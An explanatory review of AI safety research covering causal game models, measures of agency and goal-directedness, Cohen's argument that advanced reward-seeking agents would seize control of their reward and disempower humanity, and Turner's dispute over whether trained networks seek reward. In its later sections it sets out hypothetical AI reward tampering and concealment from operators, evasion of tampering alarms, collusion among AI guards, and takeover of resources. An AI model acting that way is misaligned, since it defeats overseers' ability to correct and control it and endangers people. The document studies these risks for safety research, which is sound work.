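One decision rule is relevant to another if changing the first can alter which choices are best in the second. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two driverless taxis that choose, one after the other, whether to wait outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one. The first taxi needs to know how the second will react, but the second does not need to know the first's policy because it can see where the first has parked. The second taxi's decision rule is therefore relevant to the first's but not the reverse, whereas in the hiring game each rule is relevant to the other.

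Researchers can use d-separation to determine relevance from the arrows. The incentive criteria use the same rules for the flow of information. The test is again sound and complete.

A subgame is a part of the game that the agents in it can solve without knowing the policies elsewhere. Subgames help to identify equilibria that depend on empty threats. The 2023 paper's example has two warehouse robots. Robot one fills orders quickly, which may break things, or slowly, which never does. Robot two sees which it chose and decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs any breakages but has a 50% chance of obstructing robot one. In expected payoffs, with robot one's first:

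| | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one works quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one works slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, robot two patrols whatever happens and robot one works quickly. But if robot one worked slowly, robot two would get 5 from patrolling instead of 6, so its threat to patrol is not credible. A *subgame perfect* equilibrium rules this out by requiring a best response in every subgame. Robot two then patrols only when robot one works quickly. Robot one gets 2 at either speed, so it can also work slowly in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

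In a *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium, each agent's strategy must also remain a best response when the others make rare mistakes. If robot two sometimes forgets to patrol, working quickly is worth slightly more than 2, and if it sometimes patrols when it shouldn't, working slowly is worth slightly less. Robot one should therefore work quickly. The economist Reinhard Selten devised both refinements for game trees, and Hammond and colleagues extended them to multi-agent influence diagrams in 2021.

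A stricter standard of rationality can rule out the safer outcome. In another example from the 2021 paper, two governments have cyber-defence algorithms that can attack each other. The game has two equilibria, one in which both attack and one in which neither does. Only mutual attack is trembling-hand perfect, because a side that expects even a small chance of an accidental attack does better by attacking.

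### Gains over game trees

Game theorists usually draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree, with a branch for every possible event and action. The diagram of a causal game has one node per variable. In the hiring game, the firm's decision appears four times in the tree and once in the diagram. A diagram never has to be larger than the corresponding tree and can be exponentially smaller. It also shows some facts that a tree encodes only in its numbers, such as that the firm cannot observe laziness. Hammond and colleagues proved that translating a game between the two forms preserves its Nash equilibria.

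Diagrams can also reveal more subgames than trees. Suppose only the degree mattered for the job. In the tree, the firm's decision can't be separated from the rest of the game, because the firm does not know which branch it is on. In the diagram, laziness has no arrow to the firm's payoff, so the firm's decision forms a subgame that can be solved separately. Finding more subgames rules out more empty threats and can save a lot of computing time.

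The group's open-source Python library, PyCID, draws the diagrams, finds equilibria and checks the single-agent incentive criteria. In one test, pairs of agents played a coin-matching game while one further agent won only if everybody chose heads. With nine agents, PyCID found an equilibrium about a thousand times faster from the diagram than a standard solver did from the tree. The game suited this method because it consisted almost entirely of independent pairs. Hammond and colleagues expect similar times when neither the diagram nor the tree has any subgames to exploit.

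### Costs and assumptions

Game trees are clearer for lopsided games, in which one opening move ends play and another leads to a long contest. Their theory is also more developed. A causal game may have no Nash equilibrium if agents make several decisions, forget what they knew earlier, and randomise separately at each decision. Koller and Milch's work implies a condition on the diagram that guarantees an equilibrium.

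In their examples, Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the game's structure and numerical parameters and plays a best response. The framework allows other assumptions, such as that agents settle for a payoff close to the best available. The modeller still has to specify how each agent chooses its policy, which may be what a safety researcher wants to find out about a trained neural network.

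Hammond and colleagues applied the method to British home insurance, where the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, had proposed to stop insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. They modelled two insurers with a cost of £206 per policy. Switching insurers costs customers £38 in effort, and only 72% of them are ever willing to switch. Without the ban, both firms charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. With the ban, according to the paper, one firm charges everyone £288 and the other £250, which leaves customers about £29 worse off on average. If the regulator also removed the cost of switching, both would charge £224.

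However, £288 and £250 do not appear to be equilibrium prices in the model as described. At those prices, the first firm's active customers are indifferent between staying and switching. If they stay, the second firm can attract them all by charging £249, which roughly doubles its profit. If they leave, the first firm can keep them by charging £287. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified. The model is a good example of how to express a regulator's hypotheses formally, but its forecast about the ban is unreliable.

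The single-agent incentive criteria do not automatically carry over to games. A lone agent can never lose by having more information, because it can ignore what it doesn't need. In a game, other agents may change their behaviour because they know what an agent can see. If the hiring system could not see degrees, nobody would go to university and the firm would hire everyone. The firm would still get 0.5, and workers would get 5 instead of as little as 3.5. In other games, having more information can leave an agent worse off. Hammond and colleagues called extending the incentive criteria to games "by no means trivial" and named it as their priority for later work.

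### Interventions that only some agents see

The 2023 paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Prominent researchers on causality and game theory commented on it, including Joseph Halpern, Ilya Shpitser and Vincent Conitzer. The closest earlier framework, "settable systems", represents optimisation and learning in more detail, but it works with a single set of policies and so does not capture a game's multiple possible equilibria. Much of the later work on causal games comes from the same circle of researchers, who have also pointed out some of their limitations.

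Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), all at Oxford, objected in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* that earlier work treated an intervention as visible either to every agent or to none. In their version of the hiring game, the worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that the worker doesn't know about.

They prove that every causal intervention is a combination of four basic operations: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding a variable and removing one. Their algorithm makes the changes in stages. Agents that can see only the early changes choose their policies first. The algorithm then holds those policies fixed, makes further changes and lets the better-informed agents choose theirs. In general this takes an impractical amount of computation, so the method suits games with few agents and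 actions and a simple structure.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob. If both cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one cooperates, that prisoner serves five years and the other goes free. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, for a total of four years. If only Alice hears that mutual cooperation would set them both free, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium in the game as she sees it. If she then tosses a coin to choose between cooperating and defecting, while Bob still defects, the expected total rises to 4.5 years.

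A reward that only one agent knows about can therefore make the outcome worse. The example is somewhat artificial because defecting still never leaves Alice worse off than cooperating, and she has no good reason to toss the coin.

Mishra and colleagues also use the framework to analyse commitment, in which an agent announces a binding policy before the others choose. They model this by fixing the agent's decision rule and letting the others respond. In their example, the leader earns 2 in the only equilibrium, but can earn 3 by committing to an action that would otherwise be a mistake, because the commitment changes the follower's best response.

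### Finding the agents in a system

All of this work requires someone to decide which nodes are decisions before drawing the diagram. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed using experiments to decide this. The work was mainly DeepMind's, with four of the six authors based there. Matt MacDermott was at Imperial College London, and Farquhar had moved to Oxford after starting on the project at DeepMind. The method relies on mechanism variables, which came from a then-forthcoming paper by Hammond's Oxford-led group.

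"Discovering Agents" defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and it ends up on the side it meant to reach 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.7 and going left with probability 0.3. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse starts going left, its movement is a decision and the cheese is part of its objective. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

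The experimenter alters one mechanism variable at a time and records which others change. Kenton and colleagues provide an algorithm that turns the results into a diagram with the decisions and utilities marked, and they prove the algorithm correct under stated assumptions. The method is most practical in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, since the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. A diagram showing that an RL system has an incentive may therefore describe what training would produce in that environment,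 and the finished policy need not adjust if the environment later changes.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this method requires somebody to label the mechanism variables by hand and gives only a yes-or-no result. They proposed a numerical measure instead. MacDermott and Francesco Belardinelli were at Imperial, Fox was at Oxford, and Everitt was at Google DeepMind.

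The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. To measure how far a system pursues a given goal, the researcher considers every level of success it could have. For each level, the researcher finds the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than pure chance does:

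score = average log-probability of the actions under the best-fitting policy − average log-probability under random choice

For example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal that its actions cannot affect. Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, but it changes the result of a simpler method based on earlier work. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. Scores from different tasks are therefore not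 directly comparable.

Some results are less intuitive. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such a system a negative score if that seems more natural. The measure also depends only on what the system does, not on whether it would adapt. The rock that exactly fits the pipe would apparently get the maximum score for blocking water, even though it fails the test in *Discovering Agents*.

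Researchers often don't know what a system's goal might be. They may suspect, for instance, that a recommender is trying to influence users' preferences, but not know in which direction. They can then apply the measure to a family of possible utility functions and use whichever predicts behaviour best. The choice of family matters because a broad enough one can make almost any consistent behaviour look goal-directed.

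MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms only in small experiments. In 2025 Everitt, Rohin Shah and five other researchers published a separate evaluation of goal-directedness in large language models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites both papers and, as its title suggests, treats goal-directedness as dependent on the observer. This is partly true of the 2024 measure, since its score depends on which variables the researcher treats as decisions and which goals they think to test.

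## The argument that an advanced agent takes control of its own reward (2022)

A causal diagram starts from a stated objective, but an agent that learns from reward has to work out what its rewards depend on. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022), Cohen and colleagues argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to pursue the reward signal itself and take control of whatever produces it, and that people would probably not survive this.

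### Two explanations for the same rewards

The paper's main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the box was a way to set aside the problem of measuring how good the world is. The measure is assumed to be perfect, so a better one could not prevent the failure. For the same reason, Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming", which suggests that designers could avoid the problem by describing the goal more carefully.

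At least two world-models fit the agent's past data. In the box model, reward equals the number on the box. In the camera model, reward equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls the box model "distal" and the camera model "proximal", because the box is far from the agent's computation and the camera is near it. The terms come from a philosophical puzzle about why a thought about a tree concerns the tree and not the light that reaches the eye.

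| | Box shows | Camera sees | Reward in the box model | Reward in the camera model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual happens | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The world improves | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The agent holds up a paper marked "1" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same however many rewards the agent has seen. Cohen's boxed agent had the same difficulty distinguishing the number the operator typed from the memory cell that stored it.

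The agent can use a piece of paper to distinguish between the two models. If it holds the paper in front of the box and receives a reward of 1, the box model's prediction was false. In another example, from the University of Oxford, an agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over a camera that detects smiles. Everitt and colleagues used their causal diagrams to analyse this kind of tampering.

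The test could not have favoured the box model, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera and so always matches what the camera saw. The agent could then test whether reward depends on the camera or on the wire behind it, and the evidence would again favour the cause closer to the computer. People may send a reward to indicate that something in the world satisfied them. According to the paper's abstract, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

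### Why a small probability is enough

Suppose the agent gives the camera model a probability of only 0.1. It earns 0.6 per step and has 1,000 steps left. If the camera model is true and nobody interferes, the agent can leave the paper in place and earn 1 at every step, which is 400 more in total. If the box model is true, the agent finds out after one step, removes the paper and has lost only that step's reward:

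expected gain = 0.1 × 400 = 40

expected loss = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

Even if the lost step would have earned the full reward of 1, the expected loss would be only 0.9. With these numbers, the test is worthwhile if the camera model's probability is above about 0.15%. The warehouse robot had the same kind of reason to try repairing the conveyor.

This calculation leaves out the operators. If they notice the paper and switch the agent off for good, the agent loses about 600. Even a 7% chance of discovery would make the test not worth the risk. An agent that understands this will look for a test that nobody will notice, or wait until nobody can stop it.

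### The six assumptions

Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, restates the paper's six assumptions and defends each. The argument concerns agents that plan over the long term in an environment they have to learn about. A "sufficiently advanced" agent is one that could take over the world if it tried. Cohen does not expect human-level AI to be an existential danger, except by helping to build something more capable.

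1. The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would. The paper's example is an agent that talks to a depressed patient. It could hardly do better than a human therapist if it were worse at working out what causes the patient's depression. Cohen later added an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, and has to find out early on what each game rewards. If this assumption is false, the agent may never think of the camera model.

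2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. Cohen finds it hard to see how an agent could be extremely competent while choosing badly what to find out. If this assumption is false, the agent might think of the camera model and still not test it. Cohen's own pessimistic agent is an example.

3. The agent does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box model. An agent that works in the real world has to represent cameras and computers anyway, so the camera model adds little complexity. If this assumption is false, the agent simply tries to raise the number on the box, which by stipulation is good for the world. Cohen notes that it might still seek power to do so.

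4. The agent can run a cheap test. The relevant cost is that of the cheapest test available, so anyone who denies this assumption has to explain why an extremely capable agent could not find a cheap one. If the assumption is false, the agent has no reason to experiment, and both models remain plausible.

5. If people cannot find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it. This is the reason for thinking that some plan would give the agent lasting control of its reward. Cohen regards the sealed room as a possible exception, because its walls might supply the theoretical argument. If the assumption is false, the agent may have a motive to take control but no means.

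6. An advanced agent would probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win. The game here is the contest for resources and infrastructure. If this assumption is false, people might be able to stop the agent.

In the essay, an entry for a prize from the philanthropic Future Fund, Cohen assigns a deliberately optimistic probability to each way of avoiding disaster. The estimates are 20% for successful laws, 28% for a group that stops everybody else by surveillance or force, 3% for almost nobody being careless, and 10% for every dangerously advanced agent run by careless developers happening to violate at least one assumption. These add up to 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe.

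The 10% is low because one exception is enough for a catastrophe. Cohen thinks the second, third and fourth assumptions could each fail for many agents. Cohen gives a 40% chance that the one about rational learning fails for at least two-fifths of them, but only a 5% chance that it fails for nine-tenths. These numbers make Cohen's reasoning easy to inspect, but they are one researcher's guesses, and the total depends mostly on those about politics.

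### From the camera to the world's energy

Even once the agent has accepted the camera model, holding up a piece of paper to the camera is a poor long-term plan, because people would take the paper away. The agent therefore has a reason to make sure that nobody can interfere. The University of Oxford's account compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that the agent's judgement would be unimpaired.

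Fin Moorhouse, one of Cohen's interviewers, asked why the agent would not do something easier, such as editing the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answered that it might, but the operators could still shut down the computer the next day, so the agent would need to control them as well. The agent would also have no reason to erase its memory of low rewards or rewrite its own beliefs, because no world-model that fits its data predicts more reward from doing so.

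People are only one of many threats. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and colleagues also mention asteroids and cosmic rays. More energy can always make the camera a little safer, and the agent's objective doesn't penalize energy use. In the interview, Cohen gives the example of an agent that can raise the probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The improvement is less than one in a million, but the agent will choose it if it loses no reward by doing so. People also need energy, for example to grow food. Cohen and colleagues conclude that if the agent can win the competition for energy, it will leave too little for people to survive.

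Other AI systems might be able to guard against such an agent, but Cohen doubts this would work if the guards are also reward maximisers. A more advanced agent could offer to build a helper that secures maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Cohen also considers two equally capable agents with opposite goals, and argues that this balance would be unstable because a small advantage could decide the outcome, for instance if people came to trust one agent and not the other. Cohen's case against AI guards is convincing only for guards that would tamper with their own reward if they could. A guard that imitates a human guard would not have the same motive to accept the more advanced agent's offer.

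People could also try to bargain with the agent. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), accept that a useful but weaker AI might make a mutually beneficial deal with people. They expect the deal to last only until the AI can take over, since it would then be safer not depending on people.

### Where proof gives way to judgement

Two parts of the argument are straightforward mathematics. If two models predict the evidence equally well, that evidence cannot change the ratio of their weights, and a test with a positive expected gain is worthwhile for an agent that maximises expected reward. The rest depends on assumptions that contain words such as "likely" and "probably". If each of the argument's six assumptions had a 90% chance of being true for a given agent, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold would be about 53%.

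The last assumption is also nearly true by definition, because an agent that can take over the world will win a contest with people. Cohen grants in the follow-up essay that it amounts only to the claim that "dangerous AI" is a coherent concept. The main question is therefore whether anybody will build such an agent that also has the motive to take over.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises a wider family of arguments that AI systems will seek power. He separates three claims that tend to be conflated in these arguments: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that the agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if there were no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare,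 fairness and the law also matter.

The agent in the 2022 paper has no such scruples, because its only objective is reward. Thorstad's objection therefore does little to weaken the claim about how that agent would behave. It is a stronger objection to the idea that developers will end up with such an agent. Alex Turner raised a related doubt in *Reward is not the optimization target* about whether training with reward produces agents that seek reward at all.

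Thorstad also argues that language models understand moral reasons too well to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the consequences. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. The exchange is some evidence about what current training produces, although it shows only how the model answers a hypothetical question. But the agent in the box example could know exactly what its operators want and still expect more reward from the camera.

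Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may be of little use for prediction because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. The 2022 argument is less exposed to this problem because it specifies what the agent would want to control. It still relies on a general idea of power when it moves from guarding a camera to taking the world's energy.

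### A prior that favours the box

An agent that favours simple explanations might find the box model so much simpler that it never runs a test. Cohen agrees that this can happen in chess. "The world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a model with a planet, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. An agent that can only move pieces would also find it hard to test the second model.

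Cohen replied in a forum comment that, outside such cases, the intended explanation can be "quite a bit more plausible" and a test that sacrifices little reward will still be worthwhile for an agent with a long horizon. With the earlier values of 0.6 per step for honest work and 1 per step after tampering, and a test that takes one step, the required horizon depends on the complexity of the camera model. If that model takes k more bits to describe than the box model, its prior weight is 2⁻ᵏ times that of the box model, and the test is worthwhile when the agent has more than 1.5 × 2ᵏ steps left.

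| Extra bits in the camera model | Steps needed to justify the test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 10 | about 1,500 |
| 20 | about 1.6 million |
| 100 | about 2 × 10³⁰ |

An agent that acts once a second for a century takes about three billion steps, so a difference of 31 bits, about the information in four characters of plain text, would be enough to deter it. The bias towards the box model may not need to be as enormous as Cohen suggests. But nobody knows how large the difference would be in a real system, or even which model would be simpler, since an agent that predicts its own camera images has to model the camera anyway.

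The test could also happen by accident. If a sheet of paper blows in front of the lens, the agent sees which number its reward follows. Luca Righetti, Cohen's other interviewer, suggested that the designers could cover the camera on purpose during training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that if they signal this with a button, a slightly longer camera model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button, would fit the new data. Each such step might make the camera model a little more complex, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether designers could make the difference in complexity large enough.

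Designers could also keep agents in small artificial worlds, where the camera model is far-fetched. Cohen's examples of useful systems like this are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. For now, a person has to notice that a small problem has a valuable solution. Cohen expects very advanced agents to be better at noticing such problems, which would leave operators with little reason to confine them to a small world. This prediction about incentives is plausible, but a cautious developer or a law could still require confinement.

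### Bounded reward

Cohen uses the comet example to argue that an agent already receiving the maximum reward of 1 per step still has a reason to do more, because it can always make its supply of reward a little more secure. Maximising average reward instead of the total does not remove this motive.

The limit does make risky plans less attractive. If an agent is already 99.9999% sure of permanent maximal reward, no plan can raise that probability by more than one in a million. Attacking people would be a mistake if it carried even a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all that reward. Cohen used similar reasoning to explain why an agent in this position would avoid experimenting on its own computer.

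An agent has reason to fight people only if leaving them alone is riskier. That may well be true while they can still unplug it. If it expects a 5% chance that they eventually will, a takeover is worth attempting at a 1% chance of failure but not at 10%. Once the agent is secure, it would have reason to take more energy only if doing so carried almost no risk. The prediction that it would leave people nothing therefore requires an agent that is both extremely capable and extremely confident.

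### Five remedies and Cohen's concerns

Cohen and colleagues reviewed five ways to avoid the problem. Cohen prefers to look for new ones by designing an idealised agent that violates at least one of the six assumptions.

With a short planning horizon, or myopia, the reward an agent gives up to run a test is larger relative to what it could gain. In the example with a 0.1 probability for the camera model, an agent with 13 steps left would not run the test, but one with 14 steps left would. A myopic agent can still learn from its whole history, so myopia may reduce its ability less than it seems to. Cohen has trouble imagining how an agent that cares only about the next hour could take over the world. But if a clock ends the hour, the agent may be able to break the clock and keep collecting reward. The designers then have to ask how long breaking the clock would take, which may be much less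 time than seizing power. Cohen also expects many developers to want agents with long-term goals.

The argument does not apply to imitation learning, because the system predicts what a person would do and does not maximise reward. Cohen would prefer that developers use only imitation learning. The concern is that some will want better-than-human performance.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, a compromise between imitation and maximisation. A quantilizer starts with a model of human behaviour, ranks what that model might do by expected reward, and samples from the top fraction q. If the human model gives an action probability p, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most p/q. With q = 0.1, an action with a one-in-a-million probability rises to at most one in 100,000. With q equal to one in a trillion, p/q for the same action is a million, so the limit gives no protection.

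A one-in-a-trillion quantilizer might be safe if the human model were exact, since people hardly ever do anything that would take over the world. But a learned model's predictions of what a person would do in a new situation are always somewhat uncertain. The model may give a strange plan a one-in-a-million chance merely because the data don't rule it out. A strong quantilizer can then choose the plan as if it were ordinary human behaviour. Cohen thinks designers might solve this with an imitator that gives an action probability only when there is high confidence that a person would take it, and otherwise requests another demonstration.

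Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses risk aversion, and the main concern is still whether an agent cautious enough to be safe would be useful.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes a person's actions, infers the goal they serve and pursues it, without receiving any reward. Cohen's earlier note *IRL in General Environments* pointed out that typical algorithms for this assume a simple environment with finitely many states, and that researchers often do not specify how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions. In practice, some machine has to make that record, which brings back the ambiguity of the box and the camera.

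Suppose a person tidies a warehouse while a machine records what they do. The person may want a tidy warehouse. But each of their actions also causes a human-like action to appear in the machine's records, so their goal may have been to produce those records. An agent that accepted this second explanation would seize the machine and fill it with records of human-like actions. Cohen acknowledges that the agent might initially find this explanation less plausible than a reward-learning agent would find the camera model. It seems least far-fetched when the person is giving a demonstration, because they are then acting partly to be recorded.

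### Monitoring

In the follow-up essay, Cohen applies the argument to several other proposals, including having a person approve each action. Cohen objects that a plan to gain power has to look innocent even without this check, so the check adds little protection.

Another approach is to inspect the agent's internal predictions. Suppose the designers never give a reward above 0.9. If the agent's world-model predicts a reward of 1 from some plan, the designers can tell that the plan involves tampering and switch the agent off. Cohen thinks such a warning would be very useful. But if they instead train the agent to avoid setting off the alarm, it has a reason to tamper and give itself the highest reward that won't trigger it. A good detector would let the designers stop an unsafe agent, but they would still not know how to build a safe one.

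### Agents that stop seeing their reward

In the same essay, Cohen identified an assumption that the paper had not stated separately, which is that the agent can arrange a test to distinguish the box model from the camera model. If the agent no longer sees its reward, and knows this, no such test is possible, and the best it can do is maximise a weighted average of the two.

For example, suppose the agent could raise the number on the box to 0.95 by honest work. If it also protects a paper marked "1" in front of the camera, it has fewer resources left for improving the world, so the box shows only 0.9. Honest work alone is worth 0.95 under both models. Adding the paper is worth 1 under the camera model and 0.9 under the box model, so the agent adds it only if the camera model has more than half the weight. If protecting the paper took almost no resources, the agent would do it even if the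 camera model had little weight, but it would also keep improving the world. Cohen expects a sufficiently capable agent to come close to maximising both numbers at once.

Cohen found three earlier designs with a similar property and thought the one in Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis was the most likely to work as intended, leaving aside the computation it needs. Everitt's agent estimates what rewards it would have seen if it had followed a fixed policy known to be safe, and it judges all its plans by what it would have learned from those rewards. The safe policy presumably never interferes with the camera, so the agent never gets evidence against the box model. But the agent also becomes less able to refine its understanding of its goal. Cohen expects continual learning to be so useful that few developers will give it up without a good reason.

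## Do trained systems seek reward? The dispute and the evidence (2022–2026)

The 2022 argument concerns an agent that picks its actions to maximise expected reward. Developers of large neural networks use reward to adjust a network during training, rather than writing such an agent by hand. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022, Alex Turner argued that a network trained this way probably won't come to care mainly about reward. If so, the first argument could have little bearing on the systems that companies build, even if its six assumptions are all reasonable.

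Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The warehouse robot would count as one if it reliably preferred getting reward by holding a picture of a full shelf in front of its camera to sorting parcels for no reward.

### How reward changes a network

Turner's argument is clearest for policy-gradient methods, a common family of RL algorithms. The network takes in what the agent observes and outputs a probability for each action. After the agent acts, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs:

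change in parameters = α × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

The gradient is the direction that raises this probability fastest, and α is a small number that sets the step size. In longer tasks, "reward" means the total reward that follows the action. Reward appears in the rule only as a multiplier. The network does not need to receive it as an input, and the rule works the same way whatever led the network to choose the action.

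Suppose the robot can either sort parcels for a reward of 0.5 or hold up the picture for a reward of 1. Its network has one parameter, the log-odds of holding up the picture, and p is the probability of doing so. Each time the robot holds up the picture, the parameter rises by α(1 − p). Each time it sorts, the parameter falls by 0.5αp. The average change is therefore 0.5αp(1 − p), which is always positive. With α = 0.1, the average update would bring the robot to a 50% chance of tampering after this many steps:

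| Initial probability of tampering | Steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 270 |
| 1% | about 2,200 |
| One in a million | about 20 million |

If training lasts 10,000 steps and the robot starts with a one-in-a-million chance per step of holding up the picture, it has a 99% chance of never doing so. In that case, every update makes sorting more likely, even though tampering would give twice the reward. Much of the dispute is about whether real training resembles the top or bottom row, and about what the robot will do later if it works out that holding up the picture would have given more reward.

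### Turner's case

Turner gives the example of a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Later, the robot learns what the button does. It has never acted for the sake of button presses, so Turner asks why it would want to seize the button. One possible answer is that training may have strengthened the thought "this will lead to reward". Turner replies that if the room is blue, training could also have strengthened the thought "this will lead to a blue wall", and nobody expects robots to become obsessed with blue walls.

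Turner grants the natural objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but says that this doesn't show that they seek it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't make that their goal. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

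Turner also expects a capable agent to protect the goals it already has. A robot that wants rubbish in bins can predict that pressing its own button would make it want to press buttons, and that less rubbish would then reach the bins. It therefore leaves the button alone, much as a person might refuse an addictive drug. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the post, added that the robot might still take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. This might not be much better for the people nearby than a robot that takes control of the button to get reward.

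Turner's position in the post is more cautious than the title suggests. Turner thinks some people care about reward for its own sake, and that trained agents will probably care about it to a lesser degree. Turner also accepts that AIXI would kill people and then wirehead forever, but does not believe RL training produces anything close to AIXI. In a later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner blamed the belief that RL produces reward maximisers for misdirecting thousands of hours of Turner's own work on power-seeking.

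### Convergence and exploration

Some RL algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward. One of them, value iteration, stores an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from the neighbouring ones. Suppose the robot could reach a spot six steps away where it would get a reward of 1 forever by holding up the picture. With γ = 0.9, going there is worth 0.9⁶, about 0.53, compared with 0.5 for sorting. After enough updates the estimates will reflect this difference, and the robot will leave its parcels, even if it has never been to that spot.

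The proof requires the algorithm to cover every state and action. Turner answers that an agent in the real world can't do this, because one that tried everything would soon kill itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's exploration theorem supports Turner. A useful agent therefore has to leave some things untried, and tampering may be one of them.

Wei Dai suggested in the comments that training might produce reward-seeking anyway. If the network receives its reward as an input, a curious agent may notice that its behaviour affects the reward and consider whether to increase it deliberately. Training would then reinforce any tendency to decide to do so. Pope replied that training cannot reinforce that decision if the agent never makes it. Another commenter insisted that the gradient would still push the agent towards caring about reward.

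In the robot example, both are right. The average update points towards tampering, but a robot that never samples that action never receives the updates it would produce. The case of a large network is less clear, because the same parameters affect many actions. A slight tendency to attend to reward may grow through its effect on ordinary work, even if the agent has never tampered.

### Replies from other safety researchers

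Paul Christiano thought the post underestimated how much training can distinguish between goals. For a system that understands the world well, "do what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to get more reward than "do the task", so training should move the system towards the first goal. Incomplete exploration could leave an agent committed to the task only if reward matched the task almost perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings. It can almost always score slightly higher by predicting which answer will be rated highest, so the difference between a good answer and a highly rated one comes up throughout training.

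Turner had said that an agent won't try to maximise reward. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of RL agents, would say only that it "won't necessarily" do so. In the first few examples, he argued, task and reward may coincide, and the agent may come to want either or both. If it wants the task and soon becomes clever enough to foresee how training could change it, it may avoid situations in which the two differ.

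Daniel Filan doubted that such an agent would avoid those situations for long. He argued that varied training should also reinforce a general habit of trying new things in case they work, which would lead the agent towards whatever gives the most reward. Turner expected the habit to become more selective, since people are curious about mathematics without being curious about a life of crime.

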